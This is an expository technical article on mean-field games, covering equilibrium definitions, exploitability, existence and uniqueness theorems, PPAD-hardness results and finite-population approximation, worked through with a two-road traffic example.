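# Mean-field games and machine-learning methods for computing Nash equilibria in very large populations

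## What is a mean-field game?

A mean-field game is a mathematical model of a very large population of similar agents, each pursuing its own interest and each too small to noticeably affect the rest. Commuters choosing a route to work are a standard example. One driver has almost no effect on traffic, but each driver's journey time depends on the routes that all the others choose. The model replaces the individual agents with one typical agent and a probability distribution that describes what everyone else is doing. Solving the game means finding behaviour that the typical agent has no reason to abandon when the whole population follows it.

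Mean-field games belong to both game theory and control theory. The name comes from physics, where a mean field is the averaged influence of a huge number of particles on any one of them. Economists use mean-field games to study household saving, and other researchers have applied them to pedestrian crowds, epidemics, energy production and road traffic. Machine-learning researchers have studied them since the late 2010s because this averaging lets a learning algorithm handle populations far too large for ordinary multi-agent methods.

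### From one agent to many

Mean-field games build on the Markov decision process, the usual model of a single agent that acts repeatedly under uncertainty. Time runs in steps $t = 0, 1, \dots, T-1$, where $T$ is called the horizon. At each step the agent is in some state $s$ (a location, say, or a state of health), picks an action $a$, collects a reward $r_t(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P_t(s' \mid s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action for each state and time step, and the agent wants the policy with the highest expected total reward. With finitely many states and actions, an optimal policy is easy to find by working backwards from the last step, choosing in each state the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of the next state. There is always an optimal policy that never randomises.

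In an $N$-player game, $N$ such agents share the same world, and each one's rewards and movements depend on the others. An agent's best policy therefore depends on the other agents' policies. The usual notion of a solution is the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in 1950. It is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by deviating alone. In an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, a player can gain at most $\epsilon$ by deviating alone.

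Checking a proposed equilibrium is simple in principle because each player faces an ordinary Markov decision process while the others keep to their policies (Guo and Laurière, 2026, *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*). But that process can be enormous. If each of 1,000 agents can be in any of ten places, the population has $10^{1000}$ possible configurations, and a policy that reacts to all of them needs an entry for each one. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. For this reason, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), direct multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which every agent learns its policy by trial and error, does not scale. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, also object that the standard approach requires every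 agent to know the states and characteristics of all the others, which no driver in a city does.

Finding an exact Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with only two players, a result that Chen and Deng proved in 2005 and that *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* (2014) recounts. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which computer scientists doubt that any fast general method exists. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Large games are therefore difficult both because their descriptions are enormous and because finding an equilibrium can be hard even when the description is short.

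### The crowd as a distribution

Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Mean Field Games*, rest the mean-field simplification on two assumptions. One is anonymity: a player cares how many others are in each place and does not care who they are. If two other players swap strategies, nothing changes for anyone else. The other is similarity, or homogeneity: all players have the same states, actions, rewards and laws of movement. Under anonymity, everything that matters about the crowd at time $t$ fits into the fraction of agents in each state,

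$$\mu^N_t(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s^j_t = s\},$$

where $s^j_t$ is the state of agent $j$. For the 1,000 agents in ten places, that is a list of ten fractions. As *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality* (2026) makes explicit, the list no longer contains the state of any particular agent.

Anonymity without similarity does not always make equilibria easy to compute. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014) studies games in which payoffs depend only on how many players choose each action, but payoff functions may differ between players. Finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete with as few as seven actions per player, if the permitted error shrinks exponentially with the number of players. Similarity removes this source of difficulty because all players then face the same decision problem, though the game can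 still be hard to solve.

The last step is to let $N$ grow without limit. A driver who changes roads in a group of ten shifts the split by ten percentage points; among 10,000 drivers the shift is a hundredth of a point, and in the limit it is zero. At the same time the chance events in individual lives average out, much as the share of heads settles down over many coin tosses, and the fractions follow a predictable path. The limiting distribution $\mu_t$ is the mean field. In some models it covers actions as well as states, because what matters is what people are doing as well as where they are. The representative player is one typical agent, too small to change the mean field, whose decision problem stands for everyone's. Writing $\mu = (\mu_0, \dots, \mu_{T-1})$ for the path of the whole population, that player's expected total reward from a policy $\pi$ is

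$$J(\pi;\mu) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t(s_t,a_t,\mu_t)\right],$$

with actions drawn from $\pi$ and each new state drawn from $P_t(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t,\mu_t)$.

The mean field can affect how a player moves between states or what reward the player receives. In the epidemic model that Guo and Laurière use, it affects movement between states, because a healthy person who socialises falls ill with a probability proportional to the share of the population already infected. In their model of pedestrians on a grid, crowding lowers a pedestrian's reward but doesn't change the rules of movement.

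The policy in $J$ depends only on the time step and the player's own state. Laurière and colleagues explain that this is enough information because a player who correctly anticipates the policy that everyone else uses can work out the whole path of the population in advance, so observing the population would add nothing. However, the policy is suited to the path the player expected, and it cannot adjust if the population strays from that path or if a random shock hits everyone at once.

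The amount of computation no longer grows with the number of agents. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that there is one policy to train instead of $N$, and the population histogram is the size of one agent's state space. The number of states still matters, because a mean field over every junction and every action in a large city is itself large. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) exploits the fact that rewards often depend only on a short summary of the mean field, such as the density of agents in a few regions.

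### Optimality and consistency

A mean-field equilibrium is a pair, a policy $\pi$ and a population path $\mu$, that meets two conditions:

- Optimality: $\pi$ is a best response to $\mu$, meaning that it maximises $J(\cdot\,;\mu)$ while $\mu$ stays as it is.
- Consistency: $\mu$ is the path that arises when everyone uses $\pi$. It begins at the given starting distribution $\mu_0$ and follows

$$\mu_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} \mu_t(s)\,\pi_t(a \mid s)\,P_t(s' \mid s,a,\mu_t).$$

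Put together, the conditions describe an expectation about the crowd that comes true when everybody acts on it. They also have the form of a fixed point, which is a value that some map sends back to itself. Write $\mathrm{BR}(\mu)$ for the set of best responses to $\mu$, and $\mu^{\pi}$ for the path that $\pi$ produces when the whole population uses it. Then $\pi$ is an equilibrium policy exactly when

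$$\pi \in \mathrm{BR}(\mu^{\pi}).$$

A policy is a mean-field equilibrium if it is among the best responses to the population flow it causes; several policies often tie for best. At least one equilibrium exists whenever rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the mean field, though there may be several. Under suitable conditions, an equilibrium policy is also an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the $N$-player game, with $\epsilon$ shrinking as $N$ grows.

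Algorithms rarely land exactly on an equilibrium, so the field needs a measure of how far off they are. The usual one is exploitability, the most that one agent could gain by deviating while the population stays put:

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi';\mu^{\pi}) - J(\pi;\mu^{\pi}).$$

Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $\pi$ is an equilibrium policy. It can be computed without knowing the equilibrium, by simulating the population once and solving one Markov decision process. Exploitability is in units of reward, so a low value means that nobody can gain much by deviating. A low value does not guarantee that the policy resembles an equilibrium policy, since two quite different policies may earn almost the same reward.

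### Two roads

For example, many drivers each choose once between two roads, A and B. If a share $p$ of them takes A, each driver on A receives a reward of $1.2 - p$, and each driver on B receives $1.0 - (1-p) = p$. Each road gets worse as it fills up, and A is somewhat better when the two are equally full. There are no states to move between, so the mean field is the single number $p$, and a policy is the probability of taking A. This game is related to Pigou's network, a two-road problem from economics that *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* also presents as a mean-field game.

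If $p$ is below 0.6, road A gives the higher reward and the best response is to always take A. If $p$ is above 0.6, the best response is to always take B. At exactly 0.6, both roads give a reward of 0.6, and every policy is a best response. An equilibrium policy must be both optimal and consistent, so the only equilibrium is $p = 0.6$. Always taking A is optimal against a population split 60 to 40, but it is not consistent, because the split would be 100 to 0 if everyone did it. Tossing a fair coin is consistent with $p = 0.5$, but it is not optimal, because A then gives 0.7 and B gives 0.5. A driver who tosses the coin gets 0.6 on average, while one who always takes A would get 0.7, so the exploitability is 0.1.

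| Share on A ($p$) | A pays | B pays | Average payoff | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.045 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.800 |

The single-agent problem always has a deterministic optimal policy. When $p = 0.6$ it has two, "always A" and "always B", but neither is an equilibrium policy. The representative player gains nothing by mixing 60 to 40, and the equilibrium policy does so only because the population's choices must reproduce the mean field. A best response to the correct mean field is therefore not necessarily an equilibrium policy.

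### What a planner would choose

Averaging the payoffs in the table over all drivers gives $p(1.2-p) + (1-p)p = 2.2p - 2p^2$. This average is highest at $p = 0.55$, where it is 0.605. At the equilibrium, $p = 0.6$, it is 0.600. In mean-field control, one planner chooses the policy that maximises the population's average payoff, which here gives $p = 0.55$. The planner maximises $J(\pi;\mu^{\pi})$, so changing $\pi$ also changes the mean field, whereas the representative player in the game maximises $J(\pi;\mu)$ and takes $\mu$ as given.

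The gap arises because drivers slow one another down. Suppose a few drivers move from B to A at the equilibrium. Their own payoff does not change, since it is 0.6 on both roads. But they slow down the 60% already on A and speed up the 40% still on B, and the population loses on balance. A planner takes this into account and sends only 55% of drivers to A. That split is not stable if drivers are free to choose, because anyone on B could gain 0.10 by switching. A toll of 0.10 on A would cancel that gain and make the 55% split the equilibrium.

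Laurière and colleagues measure the loss by the price of anarchy, the ratio of the planner's average to the average at the worst equilibrium. On the two roads it is about 1.008, so the loss is small, but the ratio can be far larger. In their mean-field version of the prisoner's dilemma, with a share $c$ of the population cooperating, a cooperator gets $3c - (1-c)$ and a defector gets $4c$. A defector gets exactly 1 more than a cooperator whatever the others do, so at equilibrium everyone defects and gets 0, while a planner would have everyone cooperate and get 3.

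The two problems are easy to confuse because in both the whole population ends up using one policy. The difference matters for machine learning in particular, because an algorithm that trains a shared policy to raise the population's average reward is solving the control problem. On the two roads, it would settle on 0.55, which is the right answer for a fleet of robots under one operator but the wrong prediction for commuters who choose for themselves.

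### One decision, a steady state, or a finite horizon

Mean-field games take several forms, depending on the role of time. In a static game everyone decides once, as in the two-road example. An early example in the literature concerns when people will arrive at a meeting that starts only after enough of them have turned up.

In a stationary game, the distribution of the population no longer changes, although individuals keep moving within it. The solution is one distribution and one policy that does not depend on time, and the starting distribution is one of the unknowns. Future rewards usually count for less the further off they are. For example, *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* (2026) uses a discount factor between 0 and 1.

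A finite-horizon game starts from a given distribution and runs for $T$ steps, as when a crowd heads for a particular spot. Its equilibrium is a sequence of distributions. The policy generally has to depend on the time step even if the reward function does not, because a corridor that is packed at step 3 may be empty at step 30.

### Where the idea came from

Games with infinitely many players were studied before the term "mean-field game" existed. In *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, Schmeidler (1973) extended Nash's existence theorem from finitely many players to a continuum of players, each with zero weight. He also showed that, under a restriction on payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. In the two-road example, this would mean that 60% of the drivers simply take A and 40% take B.

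In Schmeidler's game, each player decides once. Jovanovic and Rosenthal studied games played over time in *Anonymous Sequential Games* (1986 working paper, published in a journal in 1988). They proved that an equilibrium exists when the distribution of players' characteristics evolves without randomness. Bergin and Bernhardt (1989) extended the theorem to populations whose distribution is uncertain in *Anonymous Sequential Games with Aggregate Uncertainty*.

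Two groups independently developed mean-field games in the present sense in 2006 and 2007. Huang, Malhamé and Caines were control engineers motivated by problems such as wireless power control and road traffic. They observed that most work on large games was still static, and looked for strategies that are optimal against the "mass effect" of the population and together produce that same effect. They called this the Nash certainty equivalence principle, and stated it as a fixed point of two maps, one from the mass effect to the best response and one from the resulting behaviour back to the mass effect. Their population could contain several classes of agent.

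Lasry and Lions (2007) introduced the name in *Mean field games*, by analogy with statistical mechanics. The paper describes rational players with limited information who respond to large-scale quantities that their own actions create, and it works through three examples, mostly from economics and finance. Both groups' versions use continuous time and describe the equilibrium with two coupled equations. One is solved backwards from the end of the game and gives the value of each state to the representative player. The other is solved forwards from the start and gives the distribution of the population across states over time.

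According to Laurière and colleagues, this work differed from the older continuum games in that it never needed to represent the continuum of players. In a model where each of uncountably many players has a separate random path, averages over the players may not be well defined. Modeling a single representative player who faces a distribution avoids this problem. Gomes and colleagues first studied the version with discrete time and finitely many states in 2010, and most of the learning algorithms work with games of that kind.

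## When does an equilibrium exist, when is it unique, and how hard is it to find?

Guo and Laurière use Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem to prove that a finite-horizon game has an equilibrium if its rewards and transition probabilities are continuous.

More familiar fixed-point theorems cover maps that send each point to a single point, but a best-response map can send a point to several policies, because policies can tie for best. Kakutani's theorem covers maps that send each point of a closed, bounded and convex set to a subset of that set. If each subset is non-empty and convex, and the map has a closed graph (when a sequence of pairs, each made up of a point and a member of its subset, converges, the limit is also such a pair), then at least one point lies in its own subset.

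Here the points are policies, and the map sends a policy $\pi$ to all the policies that are optimal against the population path $\mu^\pi$. Policies form a convex set because a blend of two policies is again a policy. The subsets are non-empty because working backwards from the last step always produces an optimal policy. They are convex because any mixture of two equally good actions is equally good. To ensure convexity, Guo and Laurière count only policies that choose optimally in every state, including states the player never reaches. Otherwise a blend of two optimal policies could be suboptimal, because one might lead to a state that the other avoids and in which the other chooses badly. The graph is closed because a small change in $\pi$ changes the population path, and therefore the value of each action, only slightly.

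In the two-road example, the graph of the best response drops from "always A" to "always B" at $p = 0.6$. Both roads are equally good at that point, so the graph includes the vertical segment between the two values. The equilibrium is where this segment crosses the diagonal.

Without continuity, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose road A has payoff 1 when fewer than half the drivers use it and 0 otherwise, while road B always has payoff 0.5. Let $p$ be the fraction of drivers on A. If $p$ is below one half, every driver prefers A, which would make $p$ equal to 1. If $p$ is one half or more, every driver prefers B, which would make $p$ equal to 0. So no value of $p$ is an equilibrium.

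### Uniqueness through contraction

An equilibrium population path is a fixed point of the map that takes a population path, finds the best response to it and returns the path that results when everyone plays that response. If this map is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two inputs closer together by at least some fixed factor, Banach's fixed-point theorem gives exactly one equilibrium, and applying the map repeatedly converges to it.

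Whether the map contracts depends on how strongly the best response reacts to the population, and on how strongly the population path reacts to the policy. Guo and Laurière bound the reaction of the path by

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} (L_P + |S||A|)^k,$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $L_P$ measures how much the crowd affects movement. With ten states, five actions, five time steps and movement that ignores the crowd, the sum is about 6.4 million. The best response would then have to move less than one six-millionth as far as the population does. The bound is crude, but it grows so quickly with $T$ that arguments of this kind usually need a short horizon or a weak interaction.

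A small change in timing can make an equilibrium no longer unique. *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games* (2025) describes a game with two states and a single time step. An even split between the states is an equilibrium for any step length, but other equilibria appear when the step exceeds a critical length.

With finitely many actions, the contraction theorem covers only games like the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is best whatever the others do. The theorem requires the best response to be unique and to vary continuously with the population. A unique best response is deterministic, and a continuous map cannot jump from one deterministic policy to another, so the best response must be the same policy for every population. In the two-road example the best response jumps at 0.6, so the theorem does not apply. Smoothing the best response removes the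 jump, and many contraction results concern smoothed games, but smoothing also moves the equilibrium.

### Uniqueness through monotonicity

Lasry and Lions found a condition that works for any horizon and for interactions of any strength. Write $\nu_t(s,a) = \mu_t(s)\,\pi_t(a \mid s)$ for the share of the population that is in state $s$ and chooses action $a$ at time $t$. A game satisfies Lasry–Lions monotonicity if the crowd has no effect on movement and, for every two different distributions $\nu$ and $\nu'$,

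$$\sum_{s,a} \bigl(r_t(s,a,\nu) - r_t(s,a,\nu')\bigr)\bigl(\nu(s,a) - \nu'(s,a)\bigr) < 0.$$

Each term multiplies the change in a choice's reward by the change in its popularity. The sum is negative when the choices that gain people tend to lose reward. Individual terms may be positive, as long as crowding lowers rewards overall.

If the share on road A changes from $q$ to $p$, the reward on A changes by $-(p-q)$ and its popularity by $p-q$. On B, the reward changes by $p-q$ and the popularity by $-(p-q)$. Multiplying the two changes for each road and adding the results gives $-2(p-q)^2$, which is negative unless the two shares are equal. The base rewards of 1.2 and 1.0 cancel, so making one road more attractive would not affect uniqueness. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (2025) describes a broad class of one-shot games that includes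 this example. These games are monotone, at least with $\leq$ in place of $<$, because each action's payoff never rises with its own popularity and does not depend on the popularity of the others.

Two equilibria with different flows would contradict the inequality. Let $(\pi,\nu)$ and $(\pi',\nu')$ be two such equilibria. Each policy is a best response to its own flow, so

$$J(\pi;\nu) - J(\pi';\nu) \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi';\nu') - J(\pi;\nu') \ge 0.$$

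Because the crowd does not affect movement, a player who uses $\pi'$ visits states and takes actions with frequencies $\nu'$, whatever the crowd. The payoff $J(\pi';\nu)$ is therefore the sum of the rewards under $\nu$, weighted by $\nu'$. Adding the two inequalities and writing all four payoffs this way gives the monotonicity sum, totaled over time. The inequalities require this total to be at least zero, but monotonicity makes it negative.

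The argument fails if the crowd affects how players move between states. The best-known uniqueness theorem for congestion therefore does not cover the traffic model in Guo and Laurière's monograph, where congestion on a link determines how long a driver must wait before moving on. It also does not cover the epidemic model, where the infected share determines the risk of falling ill.

Monotonicity makes the equilibrium population flow unique, but not always the policy. Equilibrium policies can differ in states that nobody visits, and also in busy states if rewards depend only on where people are. Suppose two doors lead from one room to the next and crowding matters only inside the rooms. Every split between the doors then produces the same crowding, so the monotonicity sum is zero and the strict inequality fails. *Machine Learning Methods for Large Population Games with Applications in Operations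 Research* (2024) notes that it is generally harder to ensure a unique best response than a unique mean field. However, the equilibrium policy can be unique even when the best response is not, as in the two-road example.

Replacing $<$ by $\leq$ gives weak monotonicity, which permits several equilibrium flows. For example, if both roads paid 1 regardless of traffic, every split would be an equilibrium. *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games* (Aydın, Başar and Saldi, 2026) shows that under weak monotonicity the equilibrium flows form a convex set if the crowd does not affect movement and rewards change at a bounded rate as the population shifts. Any blend of two equilibrium flows is then also an equilibrium flow, so when there are several, none is isolated.

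### Potential games

In some games a single function encodes everyone's incentives. Suppose that the crowd does not affect movement and that the reward splits into a base part and a crowd part, $r_t(s,a,\nu) = r^0_t(s,a) + F_t(s,a,\nu)$. The game is a potential game if there is a function $\mathcal{F}_t$ whose slope in each direction is the crowd part:

$$F_t(s,a,\nu) = \frac{\partial \mathcal{F}_t}{\partial \nu(s,a)}(\nu).$$

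The standard example is local congestion, where the crowd part is $-\lambda\,\nu(s,a)$ for some $\lambda > 0$. People in the same state who take the same action get in each other's way, and nobody else does. The potential is

$$\mathcal{F}(\nu) = -\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)^2.$$

Adding the base rewards gives an objective whose maximum is an equilibrium. For the two roads, with $\lambda = 1$, it is

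$$1.2p + 1.0(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(p^2 + (1-p)^2\bigr).$$

Its slope is $1.2 - 2p$, the difference between the payoffs of A and B. At $p = 0.6$ the slope is zero, so no driver wants to switch.

The objective is the population's average payoff with the congestion term halved. Without the factor of one half, its maximum is the planner's 0.55. Selfish drivers therefore behave as if they were jointly maximising this objective rather than their average welfare.

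Some games both have a potential and are monotone, but the two properties are not equivalent. A game with a concave potential, such as one with local congestion, is at least weakly monotone. A population version of rock–paper–scissors is weakly monotone but has no potential, because its incentives form a cycle and no single function can increase all the way around it.

### Herding and the problem of several equilibria

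If the congestion term has the opposite sign, each option becomes more attractive as more people choose it, as with two messaging apps of equal quality. App A gives a payoff of $1 + p$ and app B gives $1 + (1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of people on A. The best response is A if more than half the population is on A, and B if fewer than half are. The equilibria are $p = 0$, $p = 1/2$ and $p = 1$. The monotonicity sum is now $+2(p-q)^2$, which has the wrong sign for every pair of distinct distributions. The game still has a potential, with maxima at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ and a minimum at $p = 1/2$.

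The middle equilibrium is unstable. If the share on A rises to 0.51, the payoff is 1.51 from A and 1.49 from B, so users have a reason to switch to A. Ruling out the even split because it is unstable still leaves two equilibria that mirror each other, and the payoffs favour neither.

Having three equilibria complicates forecasting with the model. Exploitability is zero at all three, so it cannot rank them. An algorithm may return one only because of where it started, while the real population may have settled on another. Some mean-field equilibria are especially misleading because no sequence of equilibria of the finite games approaches them, as *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games* (2026) points out. Rules for choosing among equilibria exist for particular families of games. *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium* (2025) takes its name from an older idea in game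 theory, that a credible equilibrium should survive small mistakes by the players.

Players face a coordination problem. If half of them expect everyone to choose A and the other half expect everyone to choose B, the population splits evenly and each person gets 1.5 instead of 2. A population can also settle on the worse option. If A's base reward is raised to 1.2, everyone choosing B is still an equilibrium because nobody gains by switching alone, but each person gets 2.0 instead of the 2.2 they would get if everyone chose A.

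### How hard equilibria are to find

Kakutani's theorem shows that an equilibrium exists but doesn't give a fast way to find one. In *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) prove that no fast general method exists unless every problem in the complexity class PPAD can be solved quickly. They assume only that rewards and transitions are Lipschitz, meaning that rewards and transitions change by at most a constant times the change in the mean field.

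PPAD is the class of search problems that translate efficiently into one called End of the Line. That problem concerns a network of arrows in which each node has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out. The network is too large to write down, but a short program computes the neighbours of any node. Given a node with an arrow out and none in, the task is to find another node where a line begins or ends. There must be one, because a line that begins somewhere in a finite network has to stop. Following the arrows will reach it, but the line may be exponentially long.

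Yardim and colleagues prove three cases PPAD-complete:

- In a stationary game, merely finding a stable population distribution for a fixed policy is already PPAD-complete, with no optimisation involved.
- In a finite-horizon game, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete with only two time steps and movement that ignores the crowd.
- With two time steps, crowd-independent movement and rewards that are linear in the mean field, the problem is still PPAD-complete if the required accuracy is part of the input.

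The proof for linear rewards turns any two-player game with finitely many strategies into a mean-field game. Half the population starts in a state labelled "player 1" and half in a state labelled "player 2". At the first step, each agent picks one of its player's strategies and moves to the state for that strategy, with no reward. At the second step, the agent receives the expected payoff of its strategy against the mixture of strategies in the other half of the population. The mixture in each half represents one player's mixed strategy, so an equilibrium of the mean-field game gives a Nash equilibrium of the original game. A game with three strategies per player becomes a mean-field game with eight states and three actions. All agents follow the same rules, as the similarity assumption requires, but their different starting states allow the mean-field game to represent conflict between unlike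 players.

For the stationary case, the reduction starts from the problem of finding values that satisfy all the gates in a circuit whose gates feed back into one another. Each gate becomes a state. The fraction of agents who move into that state depends on the fractions in its input states in the same way that the gate's output depends on its inputs, so a stable distribution encodes a solution of the circuit.

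Yardim and colleagues note that their theorem for linear rewards does not exclude an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the precision demanded. A stronger assumption rules out such an algorithm. This is the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, which holds that End of the Line takes exponential time. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) reports that, under this hypothesis, there is some fixed error for which computing an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with $n$ strategies each takes time $n^{\log^{1-o(1)} n}$, which is more than any polynomial. In the mean-field version of such a game, exploitability is the average of what the two players could gain by deviating, so the accuracy carries over directly and the same lower bound applies.

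Letting agents learn by trial and error does not avoid the difficulty in general. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) proves that learning rules with easily computed steps and certain other properties cannot converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game unless complexity classes that researchers believe to be distinct are equal.

The difficulty of finding an equilibrium depends on the required precision and the size of the game. For anonymous games whose $n$ players may have different payoffs, *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (Liu, 2026) shows that reaching an exponentially small error is hard even with two actions, whereas earlier proofs needed seven. With three actions, reaching an error of $1/n$ takes more than polynomial time under the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD. For any fixed number of actions, however, an existing algorithm reaches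 an error of $1/\sqrt{n}$ in polynomial time. In the mean-field constructions of Yardim and colleagues, the difficulty comes from the number of states. A one-shot mean-field game with three actions is easy to search by brute force, because a grid with steps of 0.01 has only 5,151 candidate policies. With ten states and five time steps, the same grid has about $10^{185}$ candidate policies.

### What structure buys

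PPAD-completeness describes the hardest games in a class. Typical games in the class may be easier, and the result does not apply to classes that exclude the hard constructions. In a potential game with a concave potential, an equilibrium can be found by maximizing the potential, and every local maximum is global. Even without concavity, any feasible flow that locally maximizes the potential is an equilibrium.

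Monotone games are also tractable. Aydın and colleagues give a method that requires only weak monotonicity, Lipschitz rewards and movement that does not depend on the crowd. The method solves for the flow instead of the policy. Because the crowd does not affect movement, the possible flows form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Each round shifts the flow towards higher-reward choices, pulls it slightly back towards the starting flow and projects the result onto the polytope. The projection takes polynomial time. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. If there are several equilibrium flows, the method converges to the one nearest the starting flow.

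In the two-player construction, if the players' payoff matrices are $A$ and $B$, the monotonicity sum of the resulting mean-field game depends only on $A + B$. When the two-player game is zero-sum, this sum is zero and the mean-field game is weakly monotone, so the method of Aydın and colleagues solves it. The hard cases are therefore games that are not zero-sum. Aydın and colleagues say the main limitation of their analysis is its assumption that the crowd does not affect how players move, which excludes epidemics and traffic models in which congestion lengthens the journey.

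## How well does the infinite-population answer fit a finite population?

Real populations are finite, so a mean-field equilibrium is useful only if its policy still works for a finite number $N$ of players. The central theorem of the field guarantees this when $N$ is large enough. For any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a population size beyond which players who all use the same mean-field equilibrium policy are in an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating alone.

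Guo and Laurière prove this for finite-horizon games in which rewards are continuous in the mean field and players' movement does not depend on the crowd. Doncel, Gast and Gaujal (2019), in *Discrete Mean Field Games*, let the crowd affect movement too, in a continuous-time model with finitely many states per player. *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (2026) gives a version for players whose states vary continuously under independent random noise.

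### The proof

Let $J^N(\pi',\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a player who uses $\pi'$ in the $N$-player game while the other $N-1$ players use $\pi$. Let $\hat\pi$ be a mean-field equilibrium policy and $\hat\mu$ the population path it produces. The proof by Doncel and colleagues goes through the infinite game and back:

1. By the law of large numbers, a large population that uses $\hat\pi$ stays close to $\hat\mu$. For large $N$, $J^N(\hat\pi,\hat\pi)$ is therefore within $\epsilon/2$ of $J(\hat\pi;\hat\mu)$.
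2. Against $\hat\mu$, no policy beats $\hat\pi$, so $J(\pi';\hat\mu) \le J(\hat\pi;\hat\mu)$ for every $\pi'$.
3. One deviator hardly changes a large population, so the law of large numbers applies again, and $J^N(\pi',\hat\pi)$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $J(\pi';\hat\mu)$.

Together these give

$$J^N(\pi',\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi';\hat\mu) + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} \;\le\; J(\hat\pi;\hat\mu) + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} \;\le\; J^N(\hat\pi,\hat\pi) + \epsilon.$$

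The same $N$ must work for every deviation $\pi'$, and it does because the error depends on how far the population is from its predicted path, a distance that one player barely affects.

The ordinary law of large numbers assumes independence, but players in a finite game are not quite independent. If infection spreads through a group, one member's illness makes the others' more likely. A result called propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence, covers this case. If the players start in independently drawn states, as $N$ grows any fixed handful of them behave more and more like independent copies of the representative player, and the fractions in each state approach a predictable path. When movement does not depend on the crowd, players who follow $\hat\pi$ are exactly independent at every step, so the ordinary law of large numbers is enough.

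The theorem covers deviations to any policy that depends on time and the player's own state. A deviating player might also observe the other players and avoid places that happen to be crowded. If transitions between states do not depend on the population's distribution, and rewards change at a bounded rate with it, even a player who reacts perfectly gains only an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$ from this information, because the population strays from its predicted path by only that order. The theorem does not limit what a group of players could gain by deviating together.

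### The gain on the two roads

Suppose each of $N$ drivers takes road A with probability 0.6, the equilibrium of the two-road example. If one driver takes A for certain, A carries that car plus an average of $0.6(N-1)$ others, so its expected share is $0.6 + 0.4/N$ and the driver's expected payoff is $0.6 - 0.4/N$. Taking B for certain gives an expected payoff of $0.6 - 0.6/N$. Mixing 60 to 40 gives the weighted average, $0.6 - 0.48/N$.

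The best deviation is always to take A, which gains $0.08/N$, or 0.0008 with 100 drivers and 0.000008 with 10,000. The gain arises because a driver adds one car to whichever road they take, and the mean-field model leaves that car out. The extra car does less harm on A, where the driver would probably have been anyway.

This is much better than the general rate of $1/\sqrt N$. With 100 drivers, the share on A varies by about 5 percentage points from day to day, which is $\sqrt{0.24/N}$. But the payoffs are linear, so having 5 points too many on A lowers the payoff there by as much as having 5 points too few raises it. The fluctuations therefore cancel on average, leaving only the effect of the driver's own car.

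If the payoff has a kink, the effects of busy and quiet days no longer cancel. Suppose that A's payoff falls twice as fast once its share passes 0.6, so that it equals $1.2 - p - \max(0, p - 0.6)$. The equilibrium is still $p = 0.6$, but busy days now lower A's payoff by more than quiet days raise it, so its average payoff is lower than the mean-field model predicts. A driver's best deviation is now to take B, with a gain of about $0.12/\sqrt N$. This gain falls only tenfold, from 0.012 to 0.0012, when the number of drivers rises from 100 to 10,000.

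With smooth payoffs, even curved ones, the gain from deviating can shrink faster than $1/\sqrt N$. *Strategic Index Reconstitution* (2026) studies $n$ traders who trade ahead of an announced change to a stock index. When the traders' beliefs are random, their paths differ from the mean-field prediction by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, but a trader can gain only about $1/n$ by deviating. For certain non-random beliefs, the path error is of order $1/n$ and the possible gain is of order $1/n^2$. In both cases the gain is of the order of the path error squared, as one would expect near the maximum of a smooth objective, where a small mistake lowers the payoff in proportion to its square. The guarantee applies to traders who start from zero positions, and it does not extend to play after someone has deviated from the equilibrium.

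### How the error builds up over time

In a game with several time steps, errors in the crowd's position can feed on themselves. Yardim and colleagues follow them step by step for games with finitely many states. Their measure is the distance between the actual and the predicted distribution, which is the sum over all states of the absolute differences. The players' random moves add fresh error at each step, at most about $1.26\,|S|/\sqrt N$ on average. The error from earlier steps carries over, multiplied by at most a factor $L$, which measures how strongly the next distribution reacts to the current one. After $t$ steps the expected distance is therefore at most

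$$\frac{1.26\,|S|}{\sqrt N}\,\bigl(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^t\bigr).$$

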